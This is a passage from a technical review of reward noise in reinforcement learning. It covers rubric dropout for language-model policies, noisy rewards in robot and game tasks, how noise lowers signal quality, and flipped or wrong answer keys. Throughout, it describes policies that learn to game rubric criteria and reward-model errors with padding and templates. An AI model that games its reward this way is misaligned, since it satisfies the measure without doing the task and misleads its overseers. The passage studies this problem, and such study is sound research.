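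Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach with POW3R, an existing method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ most. On the 8B medical policy, it had a late gold score of 27.0%, 1.2 points below no intervention, and the highest overclaim of any run. They suggest that it puts more pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to game. This was one run of a simplified POW3R that did not smooth the weights over time, and the difference is small compared with the variation between the two repeated runs.

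### Does dropout only slow training down?

Hiding half the criteria could easily slow learning, which would also make a policy less over-optimised at step 600. Yang and colleagues answer that the policies did equally well on their training prompts with and without dropout. When the training judge scored them on the full rubric, the dropout runs were at most 0.6 points below the runs without dropout, and the two larger models scored slightly higher with dropout on science.

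That reply is weaker than it looks, because these scores lie between 92% and 98%. A policy scoring that high can gain very little more on this measure, so two policies can have nearly the same training reward even when one uses far more padding and templates.

A better test compares policies that have been optimised to the same extent. Gao and colleagues did this for the KL penalty, measuring optimisation by divergence from the starting policy. Yang and colleagues measure it by overclaim instead. When 40% of criteria were overclaimed, the 8B medical policy had a gold score of 28.5% without dropout and 31.3% with half the criteria hidden. On science, at 35% overclaim, the scores were 50.8% without dropout and 52.5% with it.

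The science gain shrinks from 7.0 points at equal training time to 1.7 at equal overclaim. Most of the gain at equal training time is therefore consistent with dropout only delaying the decline. The medical gain is 2.0 points at equal training time and 2.8 at equal overclaim, but a repeated run could reverse a gain of that size. When Yang and colleagues extended the 8B runs to two full passes through the data, the dropout policies stayed ahead at equal overclaim, by 0.2 to 2.5 points on medical prompts and by an average of 1.6 on science. They treat this only as supporting evidence because they ran each condition once. Dropout probably gives some improvement at equal overclaim, but much less than the headline number.

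Rubric Dropout is mainly useful when developers can't tell where the gold score peaks. Those who can run the gold judge during training can stop at the peak instead. The 8B science policy without dropout peaked at a gold score of 67.5%, 10 points above the late average of the best run in the table, so stopping there would have been better than continuing with dropout. Peak scores with and without dropout were close (69.8% on science with half the criteria hidden, and 31.5% against 31.2% on medical prompts).

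### Why hiding criteria could do more than adding noise

Independent noise disturbs every response equally, whatever it contains. The disturbance from a rubric mask depends on where a response gets its advantage. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be response $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, so that its lead over the group is $u_i=\sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i}$ on the full rubric. If each criterion disappears independently with probability $f$, Yang and colleagues show that the masked lead has

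$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\,u_i,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2.$$

Two responses might each lead by 2 points, one because of a single criterion of weight 4 and the other because of four criteria of weight 1, with $\delta=0.5$ for each criterion. When half the criteria are dropped at random, both leads average 1 point, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first response and 0.5 for the second. The update is therefore less reliable for a response that leads on one criterion than for one that leads on several. Yang and colleagues compare this to ordinary dropout in neural networks, and describe the argument as motivating intuition, not an established mechanism.

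The formula also shows that the intuition is incomplete, because dropout shrinks the mean lead by the same factor for every response. In the plain policy gradient, dropout would therefore leave the target unchanged, and with enough steps the policy would still come to favour the trick.

However, the formula describes the lead before GRPO divides by the group's spread, and that division can change the average. Suppose a template satisfies a criterion of weight 4 and good content satisfies one of weight 1. Half the responses in the group meet each criterion, and meeting one is independent of meeting the other. Without dropout, the push towards the template is four times the push towards the content. If dropout hides each criterion half the time, the content criterion is sometimes the only one visible, and the division then makes its push as strong as the template's would be alone. Averaged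 over the four possible masks, the push towards the template is only 1.6 times the push towards the content.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken this effect. If four criteria of weight 1 reward the same template, hiding them independently lowers the ratio only from 4 to about 3.5, because at least one nearly always remains. Hiding them as a block brings it back to 1.6. This would explain why Block Dropout did better. It is also consistent with POW3R's poor result, since POW3R shifts weight towards the criteria that already dominate.

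The calculation uses two criteria, but real rubrics have dozens. When many of them vary within a group of responses, hiding half hardly changes the spread, so the effect is small. The effect should grow late in training, when the policy meets nearly every criterion and only a few still differ between responses. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to permanently lower the weight of the dominant criteria, without randomness. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from the change in weights rather than the randomness, just as the benefit of a random ensemble member comes from the averaging.

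It is also unclear whether redrawing the mask matters. The 600 steps covered the training prompts about 1.3 times, so for roughly the first 460 steps each prompt appeared only once, under one mask. Up to that point, permanently deleting half of each rubric before training would have had the same effect. The masks varied only between prompts, so a generic criterion such as "well-organized" could count on one prompt and not on the next. A run with permanently shortened rubrics would test whether redrawing matters, and it would take less compute because the judge would have fewer criteria to grade.

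An ordinary reward model has no such list to hide, because it returns a single number that already combines credit for length, layout and accuracy. Noise added to that number cannot weaken the credit for one without weakening the others. Dropout inside the reward model is closer to hiding single items, but the units it switches off do not correspond to separate qualities of a response.

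## Does reward noise help consistently across control tasks?

Reward noise does not help consistently in control tasks. In games, simulated robots and driving, similar noise has raised scores with one algorithm and lowered them with another. Noise that is large compared with the reward usually does harm. Most of these experiments train the policy on the task's true reward, such as points in a game, and measure its success by the same reward. Over-optimisation cannot occur in this set-up, so a gain shows only that the noise helped the policy earn more of its training reward.

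In a control task, the policy takes many actions in a row and receives a reward after each. An episode is one attempt at the task, and its total reward is the return. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to predict the rewards that will follow from a situation or an action, and use its predictions to update the policy. Reward noise also makes the critic's training targets noisy. The noise averages out there too, but the critic needs more data to become as accurate as it would without noise.

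### Three kinds of noise on five simulated robots

Khraishi and Okhrati (2023) ran the broadest comparison, in *Simple Noisy Environment Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning*. They used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In four of them a simulated body (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Humanoid or Walker2d) has to move forward, and in Pusher a robot arm has to push an object. They trained three standard algorithms for a million steps and then tested the policies without noise. PPO, which clips its updates as GRPO does, had ten runs per setting. SAC and TD3, which reuse stored experience, had five.

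Three pieces of code, called wrappers, alter the reward before the algorithm receives it. The first adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or 1. The second adds a random number drawn uniformly between −0.001 and 0.001. The third multiplies the reward by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 or between 0.8 and 1.2. Each wrapper acts on a fixed share of steps, from 1% to 100%.

None of the three changes the average reward, because the random factor averages 1. But random scaling disturbs large rewards more than small ones, so it is a poor fit for a reward model trained on comparisons, whose zero point is arbitrary. Adding 100 to all its scores would leave every preference unchanged but make the noise from scaling much larger.

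The headline gains are each the best result from 90 settings tried for that task and algorithm, including some that added noise to the observations or cut episodes short at random. With PPO on Walker2d, random scaling on 5% of steps raised the average return from 1,806 to 3,425 (90%). With SAC on HalfCheetah, the uniform noise raised it by 24%. Returns on Walker2d vary between PPO runs with a standard deviation of roughly 1,500, so an average over ten runs has a standard error of about 470. Even if no setting had any effect, the best of 90 averages would be about 1,200 points too high by chance. A baseline average one standard error too low would account for most of the remaining 400 points of the Walker2d gain.

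To avoid this selection, this table uses the full results. It gives the share of reward-noise settings, across all types, sizes and rates, that beat the runs without noise. It leaves out Pusher, where rounding produces many ties.

| Task | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 97% | 3% | 63% |
| Hopper | 24% | 60% | 23% |
| Humanoid | 93% | 73% | 7% |
| Walker2d | 31% | 20% | 93% |

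Over the whole table, 49% of settings beat the baseline, as expected if noise made no difference. The percentages for individual entries are far from 50%, which could mean that noise helps with some combinations of task and algorithm and not others. A simpler explanation is that all the settings in an entry share the same baseline of five or ten runs, so if those runs were unlucky, nearly every setting will appear to help.

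SAC's results on Humanoid fit the simpler explanation. The baseline averaged 4,072 with a standard deviation of 1,913, while most of the noisy settings ended above 5,000. Observation noise of size 0.001 also beat the baseline at every rate. Reward noise of that size seems unlikely to matter directly, since SAC earns about 9.5 points per step on HalfCheetah, thousands of times as much. The noise probably just changed the course of training, as a new random seed would.

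Scores also did not rise or fall steadily with the size or frequency of the noise. With TD3, Gaussian noise of 0.001 on 10% of steps lowered the score on all five tasks, by 34% on average. Noise a thousand times larger at the same rate did better on four of the five. With PPO, noise of size 1 on half the steps lowered all five scores, but the same noise on every step produced the best Hopper result of all. Khraishi and Okhrati describe the evidence as initial and say that the best choice of noise is not always apparent.

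### When the noise is larger than the reward

Other researchers treat reward noise as a handicap, like a faulty sensor, and look for ways to learn despite it. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added Gaussian noise to every reward. They trained PPO on four MuJoCo tasks with ten runs each, and A2C, a related algorithm, on six Atari games with three runs each. These are the average returns of the unmodified algorithms:

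| Task | No noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,392 | 977 | 339 | −131 |
| Hopper | 1,855 | 1,690 | 1,171 | 844 |
| Walker2d | 2,341 | 1,412 | 678 | 400 |
| Reacher | −6.5 | −17.3 | −22.4 | −29.1 |
| Beam Rider | 2,152 | 1,555 | 417 | 391 |
| Breakout | 252 | 223 | 114 | 7 |
| Pong | 10.0 | 0.1 | −14.6 | −20.5 |
| Q*bert | 4,540 | 3,344 | 1,584 | 413 |
| Seaquest | 1,381 | 619 | 786 | 163 |
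| Space Invaders | 630 | 543 | 421 | 218 |

Policies did worse on every task at every noise level than without noise. At σ = 0.4, the Pong policy was barely better than random play, which scores −20.7.

By contrast, Khraishi and Okhrati's PPO runs on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d scored higher than the baseline with noise of σ = 1 on every step. The results probably differ because the two groups measured rewards in different units. In another experiment, Romoff and colleagues replaced 95% of rewards with zero and reported a mean squared difference from the original rewards of 0.021 on Hopper. That figure should be 95% of the mean squared reward, so a typical reward was about 0.15. The same calculation gives about 0.065 on HalfCheetah. The simulator's own rewards are more than ten times larger, so the training code had apparently scaled them down. Noise of 0.4 was therefore about three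 times the typical reward on Hopper and six times the typical reward on HalfCheetah.

Khraishi and Okhrati's PPO policies earned at least about 1.5 points per step on these two tasks in the simulator's units. If their wrapper acted on rewards in those units, noise of size 1 was smaller than the reward. Pusher is the exception among their tasks, since its rewards average only −0.2 to −0.6 per step. Noise of size 1 on every step lowered the Pusher score with all three algorithms, although for SAC and PPO the drop was well within the variation between runs. The size of the noise is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the reward.

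Romoff and colleagues trained another network to predict the average reward for each state and action, and gave the critic these predictions instead of the noisy rewards. At σ = 0.4, using the predictions raised the HalfCheetah return from −131 to 563 and the Breakout score from 7 to 210. Without noise, scores on the MuJoCo tasks were about 8% lower on average than with the better of two baselines.

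The method works because zero-mean noise cancels over many examples. A network fitted to noisy scores from a faulty reward model would therefore recover the original scores, including the faults. Given enough data, a critic can do the same without an extra network.

Suzuki and Ogata (2021), in *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards*, found the same kind of harm on Breakout, Seaquest and Pong. They trained a version of A3C, another relative of A2C, five times per condition, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.17 or 0.22. More noise slowed learning and widened the spread of scores. As a remedy, they had the network predict the variance of the reward and gave less weight to errors where that variance was high.

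### Noise where rewards vary least

Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, took the idea of helpful noise from an experiment on people. They report that Gureckis and Love (2009) added four levels of Gaussian noise to the rewards in a game called "Farming on Mars". Performance improved with a little noise but fell with a lot. Gureckis and Love suggested that inconsistent feedback had discouraged players from settling on a simple hypothesis, so they kept trying alternatives.

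Vivanti and colleagues argue that learning algorithms can settle too early in a similar way, and show this with a two-armed slot machine. The right arm pays 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5, and the left arm always pays 0. The algorithm, Q-learning, estimates each arm's value and usually picks the arm with the higher estimate. If it considers only the immediate payment and has a learning rate of 0.05, its estimate for the right arm fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.4. Sooner or later a run of low payments pushes that estimate below zero, and the algorithm switches to the left arm. The left arm's estimate stays at zero, so the algorithm keeps favouring that arm and has little chance to correct its estimate for the right one.

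Their remedy, Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising (ASRN), adds the most noise where rewards vary least. During an initial period, it sorts rewards into groups according to how much each one changed the value estimates. It then measures the standard deviation $S_b$ of the rewards in each group $b$. From then on, each new reward in group $b$ receives Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation

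$$N_b=\sqrt{S_{\max}^2-S_b^2},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the largest of the group standard deviations. If $S_{\max}$ is 2.5, a group with a standard deviation of 1.5 receives noise of 2.0, and a group with constant rewards receives noise of 2.5. All groups end up equally noisy, and no group's average changes.

In a test with 100 simulated players, all of those without ASRN eventually chose the left arm, and most of those with ASRN chose the right one. The noise makes the left arm's estimate fluctuate too, so it sometimes falls below the right arm's and the player tries the right arm again. It is puzzling that the players without ASRN stayed on the left arm. The published update rule also counts later rewards, and under that rule the left arm's estimate shrinks towards zero while the player keeps pulling it. Players should therefore return to the right arm even without noise, provided the right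 arm's estimate is still positive.

The second test used DQN, a version of Q-learning with a neural network, to train a policy to drive through a suburb in the AirSim simulator using camera images. Training lasted 2,500 attempts, and the adaptive noise began after the first 1,000. With adaptive noise, the car drove for longer than it did without noise, whereas adding noise of the same size (σ = 0.1) to every reward shortened the drives. Vivanti and colleagues measured the longest of the last 20 drives, a measure on which an erratic policy can score as well as a good one, and they do not state how many times they repeated the training. The bandit test shows a clear mechanism, but the driving result is weak evidence that the mechanism matters in a realistic task.

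### Why better exploration is not regularisation

Exploration, which means trying actions whose value is still uncertain, is the main alternative to regularisation as an explanation for any benefit from noise. It fits the results of the experiment on people and the slot-machine test, and Khraishi and Okhrati suggest it as an explanation for their own results.

Randomised value iteration, which Osband and colleagues and later Ishfaq and colleagues (2021) studied, uses reward noise to encourage exploration. The algorithm adds random numbers to the rewards in its past data, fits its value estimates to the altered rewards, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It then repeats this with new random numbers. Suppose action A has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries and action B has averaged 0.5 over four. With noise of standard deviation 1 on each past reward, A's estimate varies by about 0.1 and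 B's by 0.5, so B's estimate is higher 42% of the time. If the averages stay the same after 10,000 tries of each, the estimates vary by only 0.01, and B's is almost never higher. The noise therefore leads the algorithm to try actions it has rarely tried, and stops affecting its choices once it has enough data.

This is useful when the reward is correct, but it can make over-optimisation worse when the reward is faulty. In the earlier example, a good response scores 1 and a bad one scores 1.2 because of a reward-model error. A policy that has rarely tried the bad response may not have learned that it scores higher. Exploration makes the policy try it more often, measure its score accurately and settle on it. To prevent this, a regulariser would have to make the bad response less attractive even after the policy has measured its score, which zero-mean noise does not do.

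Exploration also doesn't require adding noise to the final policy's reward. Khraishi and Okhrati describe a 2021 method by Sun and colleagues that adds Gaussian noise only to the reward of a separate exploring policy and trains the main policy on the original rewards.

Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020), in *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, suggest that random rewards have a regularising effect by creating a barrier to overfitting to one particular policy. They used FetchSlide, a task in which a simulated robot arm has to slide an object to a target. The normal reward is −1 at each step until the object reaches the target and 0 once it is there. During training, they added a reward of fixed size, positive or negative, at random steps. Extra penalties raised the success rate, up to a point, and extra positive rewards lowered it.

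These extra rewards do not average to zero, so they change the target of training as well as adding noise. One of the best results came from an extra penalty of −1 on every step, which involves no randomness, so the change in the average reward is enough to explain a benefit. A constant penalty matters here because the algorithm relabels about 80% of past steps as if the robot had been aiming for the place the object reached, and gives them a reward of 0. The penalty applies only to the other 20%, so it widens the gap in reward between failure and success. Vargas and colleagues also used only one random seed for training, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs.

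### Fresh noise and a fixed error

Kim, Ki and colleagues (2026) came closer to the problem of a faulty reward in *Score-Based One-step MeanFlow Policy Optimization*. They tested a new control algorithm, SOM, on a task in which each action is a point on a plane. The reward has eight peaks arranged in a circle, four high and four low. In one test, they added fresh Gaussian noise each time the algorithm queried the reward. In another, they added a fixed bump at the centre of the circle, where the true reward is almost zero. The bump resembles a reward model's error because it inflates the reward for the same actions every time.

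Kim and colleagues treat both changes as handicaps. They report that the reward landscape their method works with remained largely intact under fresh noise. They give the size of that noise inconsistently, as 0.20 and 0.30 in one place and 2.0 and 3.0 in another, for a reward that ranges from 0 to 1.

The experiments did not combine the two changes, so they did not test whether fresh noise keeps a policy away from a fixed error. The earlier example with two responses suggests that fresh noise would only delay the policy in reaching the error, because the noise averages out while the error remains.

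SOM includes a form of smoothing that could weaken some fixed errors. It improves an action using the predicted values of many nearby actions, chosen by adding random shifts. The randomness enters before the value function, as in Bishop's analysis of noisy inputs, so it flattens sharp features more than broad ones. Under a simple average over shifts with a standard deviation of 0.3, a bump of width 0.1 on the plane keeps only a tenth of its height, while a peak of width 0.3 keeps half. (SOM averages exponentials of the values, which gives high values more weight, so it would flatten a narrow bump less.) A broad error would keep as much of its height as an equally broad genuine peak. Noise added to the finished reward does not even separate narrow features from broad ones.

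### What carries over to learned rewards

Noise should harm training on a learned reward as it does on a game score, because both enter the update in the same way. The control results suggest that the harm is small when the noise is well below the typical reward and severe when the noise is several times larger than the reward. In language-model training, the size of the noise matters relative to the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, because the update uses only those differences.

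The benefits are less likely to carry over to language models. ASRN helps when an algorithm stops sampling an option after a few unlucky rewards. GRPO has no critic whose estimates those rewards could distort, and it samples several responses to every prompt. A policy can still stop producing a kind of answer, though. If noise did improve exploration, the policy might also find the reward model's errors sooner.

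Control tasks could still provide a good test of whether noise limits over-optimisation, because the simulator's reward can serve as an exact gold score. An experimenter would train a reward model on comparisons between short clips of behaviour, train a policy against it until the simulator's reward began to fall, and then repeat the run with different amounts of noise. Romoff and colleagues were partly interested in learned rewards, but they simulated the errors in such rewards by adding random numbers to the true reward, which leaves out the systematic errors that cause over-optimisation.

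The table lists the main results by task. For Khraishi and Okhrati, it includes only results with Gaussian noise of size 1 on every step, to avoid picking the best result for each task.

| Task | Algorithm | Noise on the reward (σ) | Runs | Score with noise | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Q-learning | Adaptive, up to about 2.5 | 100 | Higher | Vivanti and colleagues |
| Driving | DQN | Adaptive | Not stated | Higher | Vivanti and colleagues |
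| Driving | DQN | 0.1 on every reward | Not stated | Lower | Vivanti and colleagues |
| HalfCheetah | SAC / TD3 / PPO | 1 | 5 / 5 / 10 | Higher / lower / higher | Khraishi and Okhrati |
| Hopper | SAC / TD3 / PPO | 1 | 5 / 5 / 10 | Lower / higher / higher | Khraishi and Okhrati |
| Humanoid | SAC / TD3 / PPO | 1 | 5 / 5 / 10 | Higher / higher / lower | Khraishi and Okhrati |
| Walker2d | SAC / TD3 / PPO | 1 | 5 / 5 / 10 | Lower / lower / higher | Khraishi and Okhrati |
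| Pusher | SAC / TD3 / PPO | 1 | 5 / 5 / 10 | Lower / lower / lower | Khraishi and Okhrati |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Reacher | PPO | 0.1 to 0.4 | 10 | Lower on all four | Romoff and colleagues |
| Six Atari games | A2C | 0.1 to 0.4 | 3 | Lower on all six | Romoff and colleagues |
| Breakout, Seaquest, Pong | A3C | 0.17 and 0.22 | 5 | Slower and more variable learning | Suzuki and Ogata |
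| FetchSlide | DDPG | Random penalties, not zero-mean | 1 | Higher, up to a point | Vargas and colleagues |
| FetchSlide | DDPG | Random positive rewards, not zero-mean | 1 | Lower | Vargas and colleagues |
| Points on a plane | SOM | 0.2 and 0.3, or 2 and 3 | Not stated | Little change reported | Kim and colleagues |

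## How much does noise cost in signal quality?

Independent noise makes each score less reliable, so the policy needs more responses to learn the same thing. If the noise is as large as the natural spread of the scores, the policy needs about twice as many. Noise also makes the rewards vary more, but this extra variation is unrelated to which responses are better. Some researchers argue that it speeds up learning, but they confuse it with variation that reflects real differences between responses.

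### Ranking accuracy and reward variance

Ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the gold score. Guessing gives 50%. Reward variance describes how widely the scores differ across the responses that the current policy writes to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

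The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses. Suppose four equally likely responses have gold scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A reward model that scores them 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 has perfect accuracy, but the variance of its scores is 0.000125. A model that scores them 2, 1, 4 and 3 ranks two of the six pairs wrongly, but its variance is 1.25.

Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ raises the variance of the observed scores from $s^2$ to $s^2+\sigma^2$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the original scores. It also lowers accuracy by reversing the order of some pairs with close scores. If all the quantities are normally distributed, accuracy equals $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the training reward and the gold score. The noise multiplies $\rho$ by $s/\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}$. For a reward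 model with 66% accuracy, noise of $\sigma=s$ doubles the variance and lowers the accuracy to 61%.

### Why a reward with little variance teaches slowly

Write $g$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Since $g$ averages zero, the policy gradient is the covariance between the reward and $g$, and a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}.$$

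If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero, even if the scores rank every output correctly.

A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives are small too. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order

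$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where $\pi_{\theta(0)}$ is the starting policy. This minimum applies to the gold score as well as the proxy score. Cutting the average variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times as long.

Their next theorem shows that, for any starting policy, training with some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the gold score, while training with some almost entirely inaccurate one raises it quickly. The accurate model gives almost equal scores to all the likely responses. The inaccurate one puts nearly every pair in the wrong order, but it scores one good response far above the rest, and the policy soon learns to produce it. The proof assumes a policy with a separate adjustable weight for each response, which no real language model has, and both theorems assume exact gradients and infinitely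 small steps. In best-of-n, however, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, because only the order of the scores matters.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, using a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, for the gold score. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of preference data. The proxies had reward variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ranked 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own responses. They made a sixth reward by shrinking the gaps between the responses' gold scores without changing their order, which left a variance of 0.11.

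After one pass through the data, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the proxy score and 0.83 with the rise in the gold score. Ranking accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.76 and −0.28 respectively. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold score best, with a correlation of 0.94. The policy improved more slowly when trained on the squeezed gold score than on the inaccurate proxies. Even with the unsqueezed gold score, which had a variance of 0.26, it improved more slowly than with a proxy for the first couple of passes. With longer training on a proxy, the gold score levelled off sooner and could fall.

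These correlations come from only six rewards. Among the five ordinary proxies, higher variance always came with higher accuracy on the policy's own responses, so their effects can't be separated using those five. The negative correlations for accuracy depend on the artificially squeezed reward. The comparison with the unsqueezed gold score is better evidence that a less accurate reward can improve the policy faster at first.

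However, high variance does not guarantee a large gain in the gold score, because it speeds up learning of whatever the reward model scores highly, including its errors. In a further experiment with public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most in training. But it was inaccurate, and the gold score did not rise to match.

### Does added noise count as reward variance?

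Wei and colleagues use these theorems to explain why ReDit's noise speeds up learning. They add the variance of the noise to the variance of the reward and conclude that the time $t$ to reach a given improvement satisfies

$$t\;\ge\;\text{order of}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\operatorname{Var}[r]+\sigma^2\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

More noise lowers this minimum, so they argue that it can make training faster.

The theorem, however, concerns a fixed reward function, whose variance comes from real differences between responses. Independent noise raises the upper limit on the gradient but leaves the expected gradient unchanged. For example, if every response to a prompt scores 1, the variance and the gradient are both zero. Adding noise with $\sigma=1$ raises the observed variance to 1, and the formula then gives a finite minimum time. But the average reward cannot rise however long training lasts, because every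 response still scores 1 on average.

The argument has a further gap, because reducing a lower bound on training time doesn't necessarily shorten training. If the bound falls from ten hours to five, a twelve-hour run can still take twelve hours. Wei and colleagues also give an upper bound, which they take from the theorem about an inaccurate reward model that allows fast training. That theorem requires the model to single out a good response, which random noise doesn't do.

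Even if the formula were right, the effect would be far too small to explain why ReDit reportedly matched plain GRPO's final performance in about a tenth of the steps. ReDit's usual noise has $\sigma^2=0.00083$ for a reward between 0 and 1. If the average reward variance is 0.05, because most prompts are easy, adding this noise lowers the minimum time by about half a percent.

The variance argument therefore fails, and the speed-up needs another explanation. The non-zero gradients that Wei and colleagues plot don't explain it, because purely random updates produce them too.

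A fixed perturbation would count as reward variance, but the extra variance would only help the policy learn the perturbation itself.

### The price in responses

Let $V$ be the variance of one response's contribution to the gradient estimate without added noise. Independent noise adds $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2$ to it. To keep the same signal-to-noise ratio, the number of responses $n$ must grow in proportion to the variance, by a factor of

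$$\frac{n'}{n}=1+\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2}{V}.$$

If the size of a response's advantage is unrelated to the length of its $g$, then $V=s^2\,\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2-\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2$, so the factor is at least $1+\sigma^2/s^2$. It is close to this value when a single response's contribution is mostly random, which is typical of large models. The last column below assumes normally distributed scores.

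| Noise, $\sigma$ | Responses needed | Instead of 16 | Pairs still in their original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| half the spread ($0.5s$) | 1.25 times as many | 20 | 85% |
| equal to the spread ($s$) | 2 times as many | 32 | 75% |
| twice the spread ($2s$) | 5 times as many | 80 | 65% |

The policy has to generate and train on each of these responses, so noise equal to the spread roughly doubles the compute needed for training.

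Noise can degrade the signal much more in simple tasks. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, either response alone gives the correct gradient of −0.05 after the exact average reward is subtracted, so $V$ is zero. Once noise is added, no finite number of responses restores the original precision.

On a prompt where half the answers are right, the rewards have a spread of 0.5, so the policy needs only 0.3% more responses to offset ReDit's usual noise. The largest noise in ReDit's dose test would require a third more. On a prompt where a learned reward model's scores have a spread of 0.01, the usual noise would require more than nine times as many responses as no noise. Noise of a constant size therefore requires more additional responses if the policy's responses grow more alike during training and their scores bunch together.

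With noise of $\sigma=s$ and twice as many responses, a policy should follow roughly the same path as without noise, including any over-optimisation.

### Rewards flipped at random

Some noise is unavoidable, because automatic checkers sometimes pass wrong answers and fail right ones. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) model these mistakes as random flips, at a rate of $\rho^+$ for wrong answers and $\rho^-$ for right ones. The flips leave a fraction $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ of the signal. The paper proves that as long as $J$ is positive, GRPO keeps the policy's success rate above the reference policy's at every step.

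They also prove that training settles at a lower success rate than it would without flips. Let $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ be the reference policy's success rate, $p$ the final one, and $q=\rho^++Jp$ the share of answers that the checker passes at the end. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the final rate satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\frac{J}{\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

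With a very strong KL penalty of $\beta=2$, a success rate that starts at 50% settles at 76% without flips and at 65% if a fifth of the verdicts flip each way. With $\beta=0.1$, it ends above 99.99% in both cases. The theorem therefore predicts a negligible loss unless the penalty is strong. When the penalty is weaker, a large loss in practice probably means that the noise slowed learning and training stopped too early.

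The measured losses were large. These are final accuracies, in per cent, for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, trained with Dr. GRPO:

| $\rho^+$, $\rho^-$ | Signal left, $J$ | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 74.33 | not needed |
| 0.05, 0.15 | 0.8 | 71.11 | 71.78 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 69.40 | 71.17 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 0.5 | 65.92 | 70.58 |
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 62.21 | 68.31 |
| 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 48.38 | 56.34 |

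As in the earlier example with flipped rewards, the correction replaces each observed reward $\tilde r$ with $(\tilde r-\rho^+)/J$. Dr. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, so $\rho^+$ cancels and only the division by $J$ remains. At $J=0.5$, the correction doubles every advantage. This restores the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty, but it amplifies the random errors as much as the signal, so each verdict is as unreliable as before. With light noise, a corrected Llama model reached 71.04%, compared with 65.69% without any noise. El Mansouri and colleagues attribute this to possible regularisation, but the larger advantages may just have made the model learn faster.

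In ordinary GRPO, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the correction completely. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore divide by an estimate of what the standard deviation would have been without flips. They tested this on two learned reward models for mathematics, whose scores they converted to right or wrong. One passed 22% of wrong answers and failed 32% of right ones, while the other passed 2% and failed 39%. The full correction raised accuracy by 2.3 to 6.7 points in every combination of model, algorithm and reward model they tested.

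One of their comparisons suggests how much of this could be chance. With GRPO, they tried the correction without the new standard deviation, which by their own algebra should train the policy exactly as if there were no correction. Yet accuracy fell from 76.47% to 72.82% with one reward model and rose from 72.37% to 73.13% with the other. They take the poor results as confirmation that both steps are necessary, but a gap of 3.65 points between equivalent methods looks more like variation between runs. Four of the six gains from the full correction are smaller than that gap. The steady decline in the uncorrected column of the table is more convincing.

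### Wrong answers that follow a pattern

Systematic errors can do much more damage than random flips, even when both affect the same number of responses. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time, one common wrong answer 20% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the answer key lists the common wrong answer as correct, the checker misjudges 40% of responses, and training pushes the policy towards that mistake. If the checker instead flips 40% of its verdicts at random, right answers get an average reward of 0.6 and wrong ones 0.4, so the signal is weaker but still favours the right answer.

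Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong answer keys of this kind in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and they dispute earlier claims that training tolerates bad labels. By their account, Shao and colleagues found that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, and Lv and colleagues (2025) reported strong gains with up to 40% of rewards flipped at random.

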